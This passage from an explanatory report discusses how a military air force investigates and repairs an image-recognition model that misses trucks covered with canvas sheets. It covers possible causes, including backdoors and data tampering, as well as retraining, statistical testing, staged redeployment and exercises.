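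Finally, engineers search the training data and find only nine trucks with covered cabs among 12,000, all correctly labelled. The reference model's supplier had used hundreds, which explains why that model did better.

The percentages are guesses, and the method assumes that the results are independent given the cause, which is only roughly true. But the conclusion doesn't depend much on the initial estimates. If the investigators had initially thought a backdoor twice as likely, its final probability would have been about 10%, and an unfamiliar appearance would still have been the most likely cause, at 86%.

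Nobody yet knows whether the sheets are an attack. The crews may be using them to keep out dust or stop the windscreens from glinting. Technical tests can show how the recogniser failed but not what the opponent wanted. The evidence of intent would be stronger if the sheets appeared only on roads that the air force photographs, or if the crews changed them soon after each retraining. A captured order would be stronger still. Similarly, a hash can show that an image file changed but not whether an enemy, an insider or a contractor's faulty script changed it. The incident record should therefore have separate entries for cause and intent, and allow "unknown" for either.

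### Repairing the right thing

The repair depends heavily on the cause:

- If somebody altered data, the security team closes the way in, rebuilds the affected servers from trusted copies and runs the raw images through the system again. The model itself may need no change.
- Against a designed pattern, developers add the pattern to the training data, and the air force can keep a different type of model as a second opinion.
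- If the appearance is unfamiliar, developers retrain the model on new examples, or the air force removes those conditions from the operating envelope.
- A backdoored model has to go, along with every version that developers built from it. They should start again from checked data and from weights whose origin they know, because further training on clean pictures may leave the trigger working.
- After a sensor fault, technicians repair the camera and the air force photographs the affected ground again.
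- After a software fault, engineers correct the code and add the failed tiles to the tests for every later version.

### Collecting pictures and retraining

To deal with the canvas sheets, the air force needs pictures of covered trucks, probably thousands of them if Humphreys's estimate in RFE/RL for striped trucks is a guide. Sector 41 yields at most about 50 covered trucks a day, so collecting 2,000 pictures there would take at least 40 days. The air force can get them faster by covering 20 of its own trucks with each of five kinds of sheet in turn and photographing every combination in 20 places. Labelling 2,000 pictures at 30 seconds each takes about 17 hours.

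Pictures of 20 trucks contain much less variety than pictures of 2,000 trucks, even if there are 2,000 pictures in each case. The developers should train the model on as many confirmed enemy trucks as they can while keeping some aside for testing. No truck or day should appear in both sets, because a model can score misleadingly well if the test contains trucks from its training set. The developers also have to keep the old pictures in the training set, or the model may become worse at finding uncovered trucks.

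If the opponent learns that the air force collects photographs of covered trucks for retraining, he can put plywood decoys under covers where the aircraft will photograph them. The retrained model would then be more likely to report decoys as trucks. A second source should confirm each vehicle before its picture enters the training set.

In a radar simulation by Zhang and colleagues, retraining restored almost all the accuracy lost to metal reflectors. But the team reported this for reflectors at the centre of each vehicle. This result doesn't show that the retrained model would work against several reflectors in other positions, which is the sort of change an opponent would try next.

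### How long a repair takes

Zhang and colleagues estimate that developing a countermeasure takes days to weeks, issuing new software takes hours and training people takes weeks. The time needed to detect an attack is unpredictable. They draw a lesson from the Second World War, when both sides kept defeating each other's radio and radar equipment. Success depended on how fast a force recognised that the enemy had defeated a device, withdrew it and issued a new one. New software may reach the air force's servers weeks before all its analysts have learned when to distrust it.

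Ukrainian developers try to shorten the cycle by training small models on small datasets and retraining them often to keep up with decoys and camouflage, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a report by the US Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) based on dozens of interviews. The military can select relevant data from its own collection and let companies train on it in a protected environment. Small models make sense for cheap drones, although their training data may include fewer kinds of truck.

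There seems to be no reliable public figure for how many hours or days retraining takes in Ukraine, and Brave1 has not given one.

The best public comparison comes from the US Navy, which uses AI to find mines in sonar images. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that getting an updated model to the Navy's underwater drones used to take six months but now took less than a week. The Navy had started sending updates remotely when a drone surfaced, instead of taking it out of the water. Officials said the models need rapid retraining because a sandy seabed looks different from a rocky one.

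Yet in 2026 the Navy was still paying to get this speed. Tom's Hardware's *US Navy signs deal with AI firm for training underwater drones* describes a $99.7 million contract from that year meant to let the drones learn new kinds of mine in days instead of months. The 2024 figure may have covered only delivery of a finished model, or only some models. It is therefore safer to treat one week as a good result under favourable conditions than as a normal time for a new threat.

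Speed matters because the opponent can change the pattern again, as the Russian switch from stripes to swirls suggests. If the air force needs D days to notice a new pattern and R days to repair the model, and the opponent changes the pattern every T days, the model is out of date for a share of the time equal to

(D + R) / T

as long as D + R is less than T. With nine days to notice, six to repair and a new pattern every 30 days, this is half the time. Training the model a day faster reduces the share to 47%. Noticing the pattern after three days instead of nine reduces it to 30%, so extra spot checks may be worth more than extra computers.

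### Tests before the model returns

A retrained model has to do at least as well as the old version on ordinary trucks. If the old version found 950 of 1,000 and the new one finds 900, retraining has fixed one problem but created another. The testers should compare the versions separately for each season and type of vehicle, because a good average can hide a failure on fuel trucks in snow, for example.

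The model also has to find trucks with the new canvas sheets in pictures from days and roads that the developers left out of training. The testers then try other colours, half-covered cabs, stripes and swirls. If the model finds trucks under green canvas but misses them under brown, the opponent can defeat the repair by switching to brown canvas.

They should include covered haystacks and farm lorries too, because a model that has learned to associate canvas with military trucks is dangerous in farming areas. De Cubber told RFE/RL that developers who train a model on military buses wouldn't want it to start detecting school buses.

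Finally, a red team that has a copy of the new model and knows what the developers changed tries to fool it. The team might get two weeks and only the materials that a truck crew could obtain. If it succeeds within an afternoon using only paint, the air force may still decide to use the model, but it should expect the repair to be short-lived and plan its spot checks accordingly.

### What 300 successful trials prove

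Testers like to report that a system worked every time. The calculation that limited the printed decal's success rate after 21 failed attempts also works for a system's failure rate. After 300 independent trials without a failure, the upper limit at 95% confidence is

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

or about 1%. A single failure raises the requirement to roughly 470 trials for the same limit.

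A recogniser that normally misses 5% of trucks will practically never complete 300 trials without a miss. When testing the model alone, the testers should set a realistic limit on the miss rate and count the misses. If the model misses 15 of 300 trucks, its true miss rate is probably below 8%. The zero-failure test suits the whole procedure behind a dangerous decision, such as declaring a road clear after the recogniser, an analyst and a drone have all checked it.

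The 1% limit applies only to the conditions tested. Three hundred successes in dry summer weather with green sheets do not establish it for snow or brown sheets. Three hundred pictures of the same 20 trucks on one afternoon may provide little more evidence than 20 independent trials, for which the limit is 14%.

### Returning in stages

As with an emergency change, the new model should first run without anyone acting on its labels, while analysts keep reading all 500 tiles in sector 41. At about 50 covered trucks a day, six days will give about 300 sightings for comparing the model's labels with the analysts' readings, though many will be of the same trucks.

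| Stage | Use of the model in sector 41 | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Days 1–6 | No operational use | Finds at least 90% of the trucks that analysts find, covered or not |
| Days 7–13 | Extra source of sightings; analysts still read every tile | No unexplained cluster of misses |
| Days 14–27 | Normal use, except for declaring roads clear | Miss rate in 100 random tiles a day stays normal |
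| From day 28 | All approved uses | Review after 90 days |

If the model fails a condition, it goes back a stage. As with withdrawal, the shift supervisor can order this alone, but the higher level must approve moving the model forward. The approver should be neither the developer of the repair nor the commander who urgently wants the map. The approver needs a short statement covering the suspected cause, the test results, the red team's successful attacks and the conditions that nobody has tested.

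Drones that carry the same model also need the update, and ground crews should check the version before each flight. Otherwise a drone may still miss covered trucks a month after the ground station has started detecting them.

### Closing an incident without a cause

Sometimes none of the tests finds a problem. The investigators may have lost the relevant files, or an intermittent fault may not recur. Keeping the incident open for months occupies staff without making the system safer.

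The misses may stop because the opponent has stopped using the sheets or moved his trucks, so their stopping is not enough reason to close the case. The air force can check by running the old model on the new images without acting on its labels. If the old model still misses trucks that the new one finds, the repair is working. If both models find all the trucks, the misses stopped for some other reason and may return.

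An air force can reasonably close an incident as "cause unknown" if the system has passed its acceptance tests, the miss rate has stayed normal for a fixed period such as 60 days, and a senior officer has accepted the uncertainty in writing. The record should list the explanations that the team excluded, the ones it couldn't exclude, and the evidence that would justify reopening the case. Some restrictions should remain. For example, if the team never excluded a backdoor, the air force could keep using the recogniser to report sightings, but not as the only evidence that a road is clear.

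Replacing everything at once can also end an incident. New servers, a new camera and a newly trained model may remove the cause even if nobody identifies it, but the air force then learns nothing that would help it recognise the problem next time.

### Rehearsing the whole response

Teams can practise these decisions cheaply in a tabletop exercise. Brennen describes an In-Q-Tel scenario in which a data scientist discovers bias in a tool that is helping officials judge whether a video with grave geopolitical consequences is genuine. The air force could give its team the results from sector 41 one at a time and ask after each who would restrict the system, warn users or blame the opponent. It should give different groups the results in a different order to see whether they settle on the first plausible cause. The cause should be snow in some rounds, and at least one round should have no answer.

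The air force needs a field exercise in which a red team covers trucks on a training ground without telling the analysts when, because discussion won't show whether the archived software still runs or whether anyone can find 20 canvas sheets. Bastian's SABER programme is planned on a larger scale. According to SIGNAL Media, it will spend four months planning and then nine months running four exercises on unmanned ground vehicles, which will set baseline measures for the attacking and defending teams. It will then repeat the work with drones and turn the lessons into written procedures.

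The air force can use a simpler measure by recording three intervals: from the first covered truck to the first suspicion of a problem, from that suspicion to the warning, and from the warning to having a model that finds the trucks again. If the first interval is nine days and the other two total six, the next exercise should concentrate on the spot checks.
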